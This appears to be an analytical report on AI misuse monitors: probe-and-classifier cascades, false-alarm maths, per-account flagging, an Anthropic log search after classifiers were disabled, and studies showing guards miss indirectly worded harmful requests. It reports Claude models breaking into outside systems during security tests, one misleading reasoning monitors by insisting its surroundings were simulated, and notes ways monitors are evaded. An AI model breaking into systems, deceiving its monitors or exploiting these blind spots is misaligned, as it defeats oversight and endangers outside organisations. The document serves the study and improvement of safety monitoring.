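The chosen probe roughly matches Flash overall at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It is much weaker on attacks that develop over several turns, and it misses over two-fifths of the new jailbreaks. Some of the misses are due to the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They also write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

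Google's cascade uses a language model for a second check only when the probe's score is inconclusive. A very high score triggers a flag without that check, whereas in Anthropic's cascade a high score always leads to a second check. One combination of the probe and Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide. These findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini user traffic.

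### Rerouting to a weaker model

A false alarm does less damage if the user still gets a decent answer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer most of the requests that Fable's classifiers blocked in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

Fable is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. The two have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so they differ only in Fable's extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair concludes that Mythos without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's standard classifiers against such weapons stayed in place. The new classifiers are much broader and respond to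 whole topics: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers, and the development of advanced AI.

At launch, the system deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Much of biology is dual-use. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so Anthropic released it with the broad block, accepting that biologists would be frustrated for a while so that everyone else could use the model.

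In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often. People asking about symptoms or lab results should now usually get an answer from Fable. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, as do some that are very probably harmless but fall within a safety margin.

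The 85 percent figure shows that the classifier now interrupts far fewer people, but it doesn't measure whether the classifier also misses more dangerous requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a recall figure for either version.

Rerouting also depends on the fallback model staying weak enough. By August, that model was Claude Opus 5, which is more capable than Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers it much less useful than Fable to someone planning biological harm, but will have to reassess this each time it upgrades the fallback.

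### Specialised classifiers or a general model

A company that can't build its own classifier can buy one or use a free one. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, by researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compares several of these products with general language models told only to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. The comparison, called BELLS, uses 990 plain prompts, divided equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreaks. Half of a monitor's score depends on how few harmless prompts it flags, a quarter on how many plain harmful prompts it catches, and a quarter on how many disguised harmful prompts it catches.

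The general models clearly outperformed the specialised products. Some specialised products had learned to spot the style of a jailbreak instead of the harm in the request. They would flag a hot chocolate recipe inside a jailbreak template but miss a plain question about making a bomb. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plain harmful prompts about weapons of mass destruction or malware. The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, itself relies on a general language model.

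The comparison is somewhat unfair to products designed only to detect jailbreaks. It also dates from early 2025, covers few products and leaves out the big providers' own monitors, which outsiders could not test. Sharma and colleagues found the opposite for one of those monitors. Their trained chemical-weapons classifiers blocked more jailbreaks, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from instructions alone.

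Anthropic's classifiers start out as general language models and then receive special training, which helps reconcile these results. A monitor probably needs a general model's ability to interpret requests, and training on a narrow subject can then make it cheaper and more accurate. A bigger general model isn't always better. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16 percent of short attack requests, nearly twice as many as the cheaper Flash.

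The usual objection to a large general judge is cost, since having a model check its own traffic roughly doubles the provider's computing bill. The CeSIA researchers reply that some capable models are fairly cheap and that safety should come before cost in critical uses. But a cascade already captures much of the benefit for far less money. A capable judge also isn't necessarily a safe model, because it may recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

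### The limits of the rules and the tests

Each system with published test results covers a small part of what people might misuse a model for. Constitutional Classifiers++ covers four kinds of weapon, and Google's probes cover cyberattacks. Neither covers a fraudster's request for a convincing begging letter. Fable's topic classifiers are broader, but they too cover only subjects that Anthropic chose in advance.

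Within the subject they were trained on, the classifiers recognise some attacks that were missing from their training data. Researchers ran automated tests of the chemical-weapons version with 5,681 jailbreak attempts, built from methods they had left out when varying the training examples. The guarded model refused more than 95 percent of them. This is good evidence that live blocking can catch new methods of attack when the provider has already anticipated the harm. However, Anthropic's own researchers assembled the attempts, partly from published jailbreaks and partly from attacks their colleagues had found.

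All the robustness figures come from some form of red-teaming, so they don't account for attacks that red-teamers miss. A rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts measures how often bounty hunters succeeded on eight set questions, not the share of real misuse the system stops. Attackers with more skill, time or money may do better. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that no bounty hunter found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all the questions past the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

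## Whether ordinary traffic hides the harmful requests

When Anthropic's probe-and-classifier system ran on live traffic in December 2025, it flagged about 0.05 percent of queries. At that rate, a service with a billion exchanges would have 500,000 flags. The number of those that are real misuse depends mainly on how common misuse is.

### From base rate to precision

Suppose a monitor reads *N* exchanges. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. There are *N* × *b* harmful exchanges, and the monitor flags *N* × *b* × *r* of them. There are *N* × (1 − *b*) harmless exchanges, and it flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* of those. Precision is the true flags divided by all the flags, and *N* cancels out:

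precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When misuse is rare, 1 − *b* is close to 1, so the ratio of true flags to false ones is about *br*/*f*, where *b* is the share of requests that are misuse, *r* is the share of misuse the monitor flags, and *f* is its false-positive rate. Half the flags are correct when *f* equals *br*. For a harm that occurs in one request in a million, this requires a false-positive rate below one in a million.

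Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 of a billion exchanges are harmful, and that a monitor catches 80 percent of those but also flags 0.05 percent of the harmless ones. It would catch 800 harmful exchanges, miss 200, and flag about 500,000 harmless ones, or about 625 false alarms for every real case. At five minutes a flag, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 21 years to review them all.

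A provider can reduce the number of flags people must review by running a second, more careful check on them. If that check keeps 90 percent of the true flags and 0.1 percent of the false ones, 720 true flags and about 500 false ones remain, a precision of 59 percent. One person could read them all in about three weeks.

The base rate in this example is a guess. It is probably too low for spam and could be too high for biological weapons. The next table changes only the base rate.

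| Base rate | Harmful exchanges in a billion | Precision after the first check | Precision after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 14% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1.6% | 94% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 0.16% | 59% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 0.016% | 13% |

### When both checks make the same mistakes

The second check in the example has to clear 99.9 percent of the false flags. This is much harder than clearing 99.9 percent of ordinary traffic, because the false flags are the most suspicious-looking harmless exchanges in the billion. The second check may flag a student's question about how anthrax spreads for the same reason the first did. If the second check kept 10 percent of the false flags instead of 0.1 percent, 50,000 would remain and precision would fall to 1.4 percent. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the first,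 it would clear none of the false flags.

The second check also never receives the 200 harmful exchanges that the first one missed. Adding stages to this kind of cascade can raise precision but can only lower recall, which here falls from 80 to 72 percent.

In practice, a second check can lose more true flags than that. Anthropic uses a two-stage system to look for bad behaviour by AI agents inside the company. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report of the same name, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but in two cases lost most of the true positives. If a second check cut false flags by that factor in the illustrative billion and kept half the true ones, it would leave 400 true flags and 2,700 false ones, a precision of 13 percent.

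Thezvi argues that missing some true positives is tolerable if the misses are random, since repeated misbehaviour will eventually be caught. The danger is misses that follow a predictable pattern. Anthropic found such a pattern when it studied four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The new offline monitors it tested, which read a model's written reasoning, missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because they were misled by the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. A second monitor that relied on the same reasoning would probably have missed it too, which is a good reason to build the two stages differently, as Anthropic did with its probe and classifier.

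### Counting flags per account

Providers usually know which exchanges come from the same account, so they can consider an account's flags together instead of judging each exchange alone. If false alarms are random, they will be spread thinly across many accounts, while someone who keeps asking for harmful help will get several flags.

At a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent, a harmless account with 1,000 exchanges gets half a false flag on average. The number of flags follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare, independent events, so the chance of five or more is about 1 in 5,800. Even a much weaker monitor that catches only 20 percent of harmful requests would flag an account with 50 such requests ten times on average, with a 98 percent chance of at least five flags.

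To see how this affects precision, suppose the illustrative billion exchanges come from a million accounts with 1,000 exchanges each, and 20 of those accounts sent all 1,000 harmful requests, 50 each. Recall is 20 percent throughout.

| Flags needed before review | Harmless accounts reviewed | Harmful accounts reviewed (of 20) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 393,000 | 20 | 0.005% |
| 3 | 14,400 | 20 | 0.14% |
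| 5 | 172 | 20 | 10% |
| 6 | 14 | 19 | 57% |
| 7 | 1 | 18 | 95% |

In this example, with a threshold of seven flags and no second check, a monitor that misses four out of five harmful requests still finds 18 of the 20 people sending them, with about one false alarm.

A provider also gets low recall if it reads only part of its traffic to save money. A monitor with 80 percent recall that reads a random quarter of exchanges catches 20 percent of the harmful ones. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic checks a 25 percent sample of the potentially impactful actions that common coding agents take inside the company. For customer traffic, Anthropic reports that it caught several attacks through hijacked accounts only by looking across many requests over time. It cites such cases as one reason it wants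 to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days.

In some ways, the table makes the method look more effective than it is. Real accounts vary widely in size, and a harmless one with 20,000 exchanges would collect ten false flags, as many as the attacker's account. The provider therefore has to compare each account's count with the number expected from a harmless account with as much traffic. Where a company's customers share one account, the provider also has to count flags by safety identifier. Counting flags doesn't help catch a person who makes a single harmful request or spreads requests over accounts that the provider can't link.

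Little public evidence shows how often providers wrongly act against whole accounts. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned about 1,700 bans, or 3 percent of the number of appeals. This isn't a false-positive rate, because some wrongly banned users never appeal, some appeals come from users who did break the rules, and a reviewer can repeat the original mistake. The figure also covers bans for every reason, including ones unrelated to the kinds of monitor discussed here.

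### The virologist

The calculation doesn't hold for people whose ordinary work looks dangerous. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of a virologist's exchanges, a hundred times the average rate. After 1,000 exchanges, the virologist would have about 50 flags, five times as many as the attacker. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging the virologist's account would therefore miss the attacker.

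Even a small number of such users can sharply lower precision. If 100 of the million accounts belong to virologists like this one, a threshold of seven flags catches all 100 along with the 18 harmful accounts, and precision falls from 95 percent to 15 percent. A cybersecurity classifier would have the same problem with most security researchers.

Even in a large volume of traffic, a provider can easily find everyone who asks about dangerous viruses, but the text of their requests may not show which of them intend to use the answers for an attack.

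One remedy is to find out who the users are. In an October 2024 plan on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) proposed to assess how trustworthy potential partners were overall and how beneficial their work was before adjusting safeguards for them. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* (2026) lists manual vetting of users who are exempt from the blocking classifiers among its protections. Vetting removes many false alarms at once. But if a vetted user turns out to be malicious, or someone steals their account, the attacker faces one fewer safeguard, so the provider still needs to watch for changes in how the account is used.

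### Setting a limit on false alarms

These examples assumed a false-positive rate. In practice the rate depends on the monitor's threshold, and statistics can help a provider choose one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple way to choose the threshold for a monitor that scores an answer or conversation for safety as it unfolds and raises an alarm the first time the score drops below the threshold.

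The provider first collects *n* harmless examples, runs the monitor on them and counts the false alarms, *k*, at each possible threshold. It then picks the highest threshold, which catches the most misuse, that satisfies

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is the highest false-alarm rate the provider will accept. The added ones allow for the chance that the next harmless example is worse than any in the sample. With 20,000 examples and a limit of 0.05 percent, the monitor may raise at most nine false alarms. With fewer than 1,999 examples no useful threshold qualifies, because even a perfect record leaves the left side above the limit.

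This method, called conformal risk control, keeps the false-alarm rate under the limit on average across the samples a provider might draw, but a threshold set from any one sample could still exceed it. A stricter version replaces the left side with an upper confidence bound, so that the limit holds for, say, 95 percent of samples. By the rule of three, a provider would then need about 6,000 harmless examples with no false alarms to guarantee a limit of 0.05 percent. The stricter version also sets a more cautious threshold, which misses more misuse.

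Both guarantees assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the live traffic and that someone has labelled them correctly. For false alarms on rare harms, these conditions are easier to meet than they seem. If one exchange in a million is harmful, a random sample of 20,000 has a 98 percent chance of containing no harmful exchanges, so the provider could treat the whole sample as harmless. It would have to draw new samples as its users and products change.

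Schirmer and colleagues also show how to limit missed detections instead, but their method needs labelled examples of misuse that resemble future misuse. A provider would have to take many of these examples from red-teaming, and real attackers may behave differently. Providers can therefore limit false alarms with some confidence, but the share of misuse they catch remains uncertain.

A monitor with better scores catches more misuse under a given limit. Schirmer and colleagues used a small model trained to spot harmful text word by word, and it caught nearly all the harmful answers in a matching test set. Llama Guard, an off-the-shelf safety classifier from Meta, caught fewer than 80 percent of the successful attacks in the crowdworkers' conversations that Ganguli and colleagues collected. In a separate test on mathematics, with a false-alarm limit of 30 percent, a dedicated checking model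 caught over 90 percent of wrong solutions. Using the solving model's own confidence, which takes almost no extra computation, caught about half.

These limits are far too loose for a large service. Schirmer and colleagues list limits ranging from 5 to 50 percent for the mathematics test, and even 5 percent would mean 50 million false flags in a billion exchanges. The method works in principle at 0.05 percent, but their results don't show how high its recall would be at that limit.

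A limit on the average flag rate also doesn't protect every group of users. If virologists send one exchange in 10,000, flagging 5 percent of their exchanges adds only 0.0005 percentage points to the overall rate. To protect them, a provider would have to set a separate limit using examples of their work and accept that the monitor would miss more misuse that resembles it.

### A search through 133 million exchanges

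Anthropic has disclosed one large search of this kind, which it ran after discovering that part of its monitoring had been off for eleven months. The company activated its stronger safeguards, including classifiers against biological weapons, in May 2025. It also pays contractors through outside vendors to talk to its models and judge the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which describes the August 2026 Risk Report, the classifiers blocked nothing on the contractors' platforms until April 2026.

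The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so no suspicious exchange reached a reviewer. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, an average of some 2,700 each. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about, so someone planning an attack could probably have been hired as a red-teamer.

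The transcripts still existed, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people had sent during the gap and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No reading reported |
| Contractors' red-teaming exercises | 378 | A random 30 |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

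Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Ai.rud.is accepts that getting dangerous help would take weeks of repeated use, but argues that an eleven-month failure that also disabled its own logging is serious regardless of the outcome.

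False alarms did not overwhelm this search, which flagged about one transcript for every 110,000 exchanges. Anthropic knew where each transcript came from, so it could set aside 95 percent of them as testing. That kind of context would also help in the virologist's case. At the rate of the remaining 62, a day of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic would produce about 1,200 transcripts to read, which a company of OpenAI's size could manage.

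A low number of flags can also mean low recall, and The Next Web gives no recall figure for Sonnet 5 on this task. Suppose it catches each harmful transcript independently with probability *r*. The chance of missing all *h* harmful transcripts is then (1 − *r*)^*h*. If it caught none and recall was 80 percent, even two harmful transcripts would be unlikely at 95 percent confidence. At the same confidence level, there could have been up to 13 with 20 percent recall, or nearly 300 with 1 percent.

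The result is more reassuring about sustained misuse. At 20 percent recall, a contractor with 50 harmful transcripts would have only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of avoiding every flag. At 1 percent recall, the chance would be 61 percent. The contractor would be likely to avoid every flag only if Sonnet 5 were very poor at the task or a disguise fooled it every time, which is conceivable, especially if Sonnet 5 saw only the human side of each conversation.

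The evidence is weaker for the red-teaming transcripts. If 34 of the 378 had come from someone with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5 percent of the time. A malicious contractor's requests would also most likely be in this group, since asking dangerous questions was part of the job. Even someone reading those requests might not recognize the intent behind them, because contractors had been told to ask for forbidden things.

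The result comes from contractors' traffic, so it is not an estimate of misuse by the public. Contractors work on assigned tasks, a vendor knows who they are, and they can lose their income by breaking the rules, whereas a member of the public can sign up with a project already in mind and pursue it for weeks. Contractors also red-team far more than ordinary users do, which raises the share of exchanges that look harmful. In April 2026, however, an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, which ran without the biological classifiers for about two weeks.

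Anthropic concluded from the gap that it is more likely to have other failures it does not know about. It raised its risk rating for February 2026 from "very low" to "low" because the February report had not considered the contractors' platforms. Setting thresholds more carefully would not have helped there, since the flags never reached anyone.

### What volume can and cannot hide

An even larger search suggests that a rare event can be found in a huge volume of transcripts if it leaves a distinctive trace. After the break-ins during security tests, Anthropic looked for further cases in about 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training. A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious, which is roughly one incident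 per 120 million transcripts.

The first scan could flag far more than 0.05 percent because a model, not a person, read what it flagged. Finding all four known cases is only modest evidence of high recall. A search with an independent 50 percent chance of catching each case would still find all four 6 percent of the time. An earlier, more hurried search covered about 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic believed could have involved internet access, but it missed the fourth incident because it left out a whole set of transcripts.

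Break-ins are also easier to search for than most misuse by customers. An agent that attacks a real company has to contact it, which leaves an address in the transcript. A harmful request for help with a virus may contain only what a vaccine researcher would also write.

Ordinary traffic hides some kinds of misuse much better than others. Even a monitor that misses many harmful requests is likely to catch an account that keeps sending them, provided that the account's owner has no innocent reason to ask and the monitor doesn't miss every request for the same reason. A single harmful request is easy to hide unless it is unmistakable, because a threshold low enough to flag it also flags thousands of harmless ones. In a field with many legitimate researchers, even a long series of harmful requests may look like ordinary work.

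Anthropic thinks that an attacker seeking biological weapons needs sustained help, which would make its flags per account more informative than its flags per exchange. Thezvi doubts it. A would-be attacker may have most of the necessary skills and be stuck on one problem, so a single good answer could make a substantial difference. Counting flags would not find that person, and the provider would have to recognise the one exchange that mattered.

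## Whether monitors catch the requests a model would answer

The calculations so far have used one recall figure for each monitor, covering all harmful requests. But the model refuses many of those requests on its own. If a blocking classifier flags a request that the model would have refused, the user gets no harmful help either way.

Recall on answered requests leaves these cases out: it is the share of flagged requests among the harmful ones that the model would answer. Let *a* be the share of harmful requests that the model answers, *u* the monitor's recall on those, and *v* its recall on the ones the model refuses. Ordinary recall is a weighted average of the two:

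recall = *au* + (1 − *a*)*v*

When the model refuses most harmful requests, *a* is small, so ordinary recall depends almost entirely on *v*, the share of refused requests that the monitor flags. But the share of harmful requests that lead to a harmful answer is *a*(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of answered requests that the monitor flags, and this doesn't depend on *v*. Suppose a model answers 71 of 647 harmful requests. A monitor that flags only the 576 refused requests has 89 percent recall but blocks no harmful answers, while one that flags only the 71 answered requests has 11 percent recall and blocks them all.

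Flags on refused requests still count towards an account's total in log review. But an account gets no flags if its first request uses wording that the model answers and the monitor misses.

### One request in three wordings

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how often monitors catch the requests a model would answer. He took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite each one so that it existed in indirect, direct and blunt versions, which ask for the same thing but differ in how openly they state the aim. Two people checked 100 of these sets. One judged that the intent stayed the same in 97 sets, and the other in all 100. They usually agreed on which version was indirect but often disagreed with the intended order of the other two.

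Karne then sent every version to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google (one that anyone can download and run), and collected eight replies to each. He counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight replies gave the harmful help. Of the 647 requests, Gemma answered 12 (2 percent) in the blunt version, 71 (11 percent) in the direct version and 340 (53 percent) in the indirect version.

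Karne graded Gemma's answers against the original requests to test whether the indirect versions were milder and Gemma was right to answer them. Gemma refused the blunt version of 344 requests all eight times but answered a softer version. For 297 of these requests, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. Human annotators judged nearly all of 200 sampled answers usable for the original purpose. But the answers were at most 512 tokens long, so they can't have contained very detailed instructions.

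### Recall on refused and answered requests

Karne tested seven monitors on these requests. Four are text guards, which are language models that label a prompt as safe or unsafe, and two are probes on Gemma's activations. The last, Latent Guard, compares the activations at the end of a request with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat.

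| Monitor | Indirect, refused | Indirect, answered | Direct, refused | Direct, answered | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 83% | 35% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 91% | 69% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 89% | 73% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 78% | 39% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 84% | 35% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 97% | 68% | 259 |
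| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 78% | 28% | 261 |

The percentages are recall. The last column counts the requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered in a softer wording that the monitor failed to flag.

Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones. With indirect wording the ratio ranged from 1.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard to 6.4 for Llama Guard 3. Average recall would also lead a provider to choose the wrong monitor. On direct requests the attention probe had the highest average, 94 percent, and gpt-oss-safeguard had one of the lowest, 74 percent. Yet gpt-oss-safeguard missed the fewest of the 344 requests and the attention probe missed 106 more. (The gpt-oss-safeguard figures are noisy, since its verdict on about a fifth of requests changed from one run to the next. Karne used the majority of three runs.)

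One weakness of the ratios is that, at any one level of wording, the requests Gemma answered are different from those it refused. Gemma may answer the less serious ones, which a monitor might reasonably rate lower. Karne split the requests into eight types of harm, and the ratio across the text guards stayed above 1 in each, ranging from 1.13 to 1.88. These types are broad, so severity could still explain part of the gap. The 344 requests are better evidence because each request stays the same while its wording changes. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94 percent of all the blunt requests and 15 percent of the same requests in indirect form. The rate for gpt-oss-safeguard fell much less, from 76 to 59 percent.

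The results were similar when Karne replaced Gemma with Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. The best text guard missed 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen answered only in softer wording. However, the ratio for gpt-oss-safeguard with indirect wording was 1.0, so that guard's problem was low recall on indirect requests in general.

### Why the model and the monitor miss the same requests

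Karne's explanation is that both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. He tested this inside only one guard, Qwen3Guard. Using half of the requests, he calculated the average change in the guard's activations from the indirect to the blunt version. He then added that change to the guard's activations for indirect requests from the other half, without changing the text. Among the requests Gemma had answered, the share the guard flagged rose from 26 to 100 percent. A random change of the same size had no effect. A change calculated from the indirect and blunt versions of harmless requests alone raised the share to 96 percent, which is strong evidence that this guard responds to bluntness itself.

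Monitors that read a model's activations may also be detecting the model's decision to refuse a request rather than harm in the request itself. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* by comparing pairs of models on prompts that one refused and the other answered. If a monitor responds only to the request, its score can't follow both models' decisions on those prompts. Their measure is 0 for a monitor whose score doesn't depend on which model it is reading, and about 0.45 for one that directly reads the model's chance of starting its reply with a refusal. Latent Guard scored 0.04 when it read activations at the end of the user's request and 0.23 when it read them just before the reply began.

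Latent Guard also caught more harmful prompts from the later position. Mishra and colleagues tested 15 open models on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, which other researchers or a language model had reworded to make them harder to classify. The median model refused 32 percent of the harmful prompts and 4.5 percent of the harmless ones. Latent Guard caught 23 percent of the harmful prompts from the earlier position and 44 percent from the later one when its threshold was set to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

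In the notation above, a monitor's gain over the model's own refusals is

*au* − (1 − *a*)(1 − *v*)

At the later position, Latent Guard flagged 94 percent of refused prompts and 18 percent of answered ones. The gain is therefore about 0.68 × 0.18 − 0.32 × 0.06, or 10 percentage points. The first term is the share of all prompts that the model answered and the monitor caught, and the second is the share that the model refused and the monitor missed. (The median of the 15 models' separate gains is 7 points.) A provider would run the monitor in addition to the model's refusals, so it would gain the full 12 points of the first term but would also have to accept both sets of false alarms.

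Mishra and colleagues tried 38 activation monitors. Every monitor that was clearly better than the model's refusals at identifying harmful requests also tracked the model's decision about whether to answer. Such a monitor can catch a request that the model nearly refused, but it is a poor check on a model that is fully willing to answer.

Their figures for answered prompts are less reliable than Karne's. They counted a reply as an answer if it contained no refusal phrase from a list. When they had another model check 135 such replies, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded in ways the list didn't cover. The 18 percent is therefore recall measured mostly on replies that didn't give harmful help.

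One monitor in the study, Jev, did much better than Llama Guard 3, flagging 52 percent of answered prompts compared with 19 percent. Jev is a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text with a probability. It still flags refused prompts more often, at 92 percent, and its developer, TypeSafe, has not published the model's size or training data. But the result suggests that a capable monitor, built separately from the model it protects, can close much of the gap.

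### Combining monitors

Karne tried all 21 pairs of his seven monitors, flagging a request if either monitor did. No pair caught more requests than gpt-oss-safeguard alone when false alarms were limited to 1 percent of harmless prompts. At the monitors' original thresholds, the best pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair also flagged 1.8 percent of harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have missed only 116 at that rate. Keeping a pair within 1 percent meant raising both thresholds, and the best pair then missed 163. All seven monitors together missed 184 at the same limit.

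Karne blames a shared blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss the same requests more often than chance would predict. But splitting the false-alarm budget between two monitors seems to matter more. Even if the two monitors in the best pair had missed requests independently of each other, the pair would still have missed 149, hardly fewer than the 153 that the best single monitor missed.

Averaging two monitors' scores is closer to what Anthropic does with its probe and classifier. In Karne's tests, averaging beat the best single monitor for one of the 21 pairs, and that pair missed 133 requests.

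### Retraining a guard

Retraining worked much better than combining. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered 105 of those 197 in their indirect form. After each round of training, he reset the threshold so that Qwen3Guard flagged 1 percent of ordinary harmless prompts.

| Training examples | Recall on answered indirect requests | False positives: harmless, indirect wording | False positives: harmless, alarming words | Recall on 24 other test sets |
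|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

When all the indirect training examples were harmful, the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm and flagged 16 percent of harmless indirect requests. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings mostly fixed this. The guard still flagged 9 percent of harmless prompts that contain a violent or criminal word, such as a programmer's question about killing a process. In the last version, adding harmless examples with such words and penalising the guard for changing its scores on harmless text halved that rate.

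Adding more harmless examples doesn't always help. Karne also added 1,350 harmless prompts from a benchmark of requests that sound harmful. Recall on the 24 other test sets fell back to 44 percent, probably because those prompts use indirect wording and training on them led the guard to ignore such wording.

A provider should expect a smaller gain than the jump from 24 to 89 percent, because the same language model wrote the training and test versions in the same style. On the 24 other test sets, recall rose by only 11 points. The extra false alarms would also mainly affect people whose work involves alarming words, including many security researchers.

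A stricter threshold reduces these false alarms. When the guards could flag at most 0.1 percent of ordinary prompts, the original guard caught none of the indirect requests that a model had answered. The last version in the table caught 60 percent of them and flagged none of the harmless prompts with alarming words.

### Monitors that read the reply

The text guards in Karne's study check only the request. A monitor that also reads the reply can detect whether the model refused, and Pramod and colleagues tested how well monitors use that information. Their benchmark includes 1,644 control conversations. Each copies the start of a harmful conversation, but then the AI agent refuses to continue.

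In the controls where the agent refuses at the first harmful step, it does nothing harmful. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these conversations with most of the language models tested, although their thresholds allowed false alarms on only 10 percent of ordinary harmless conversations. The monitors raised these flags before the refusal, often on preparatory steps. A monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation did worse, flagging 82 to 99 percent with nearly every model. It typically rated the refusal 8 or 9 out of 10 for suspicion, apparently because a refusal to help with fraud confirms that the user wanted fraud.

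For a blocking classifier these are wasted flags. For log review many would be useful, because the user did ask for something harmful.

The action monitors did recognise refusals. In 561 of 582 pairs of conversations that were identical up to the decisive step, one monitor rated the harmful action as more suspicious than the refusal. The reply therefore gives a monitor information that a guard reading only prompts lacks. But with the false-positive rate limited to 2 percent, five of the six main combinations of monitor and task that used Gemma had no usable threshold. All of these conversations are synthetic, and one model wrote nearly all of the agent's side.

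### How far the findings reach deployed systems

Karne's results apply most directly to monitors that screen only requests, as Google's probes for Gemini do. Even to those probes, the results apply only loosely, because the probes cover cyberattacks and just 37 of Karne's requests concern that subject. On those 37, the text guards together caught refused requests 1.18 times as often as answered ones, and WildGuard caught answered requests more often than refused ones.

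Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together, and a harmful answer may be easy to recognise even when the request is indirect. Its training data also includes paraphrases and harmless examples, like the training data for Karne's better versions. The topic classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should also depend less on wording, because they respond to virology as a subject whether or not the user states an aim.

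Automated tests of Anthropic's earlier chemical-weapons classifiers give a rough estimate of recall on requests a model would answer. The classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86 percent to under 5 percent. If they never made a failed jailbreak succeed, they stopped at least 94 percent of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked. That is far above the 55 percent recall that Karne's best monitor achieved on indirect requests. But a jailbreak may disguise a blunt request, so the classifiers could do worse on requests that are simply indirect. Karne's data can't be used to resolve this for biological weapons either, because he had to leave out 29 requests, mostly biological ones, that the model he used for rewriting refused to rewrite.

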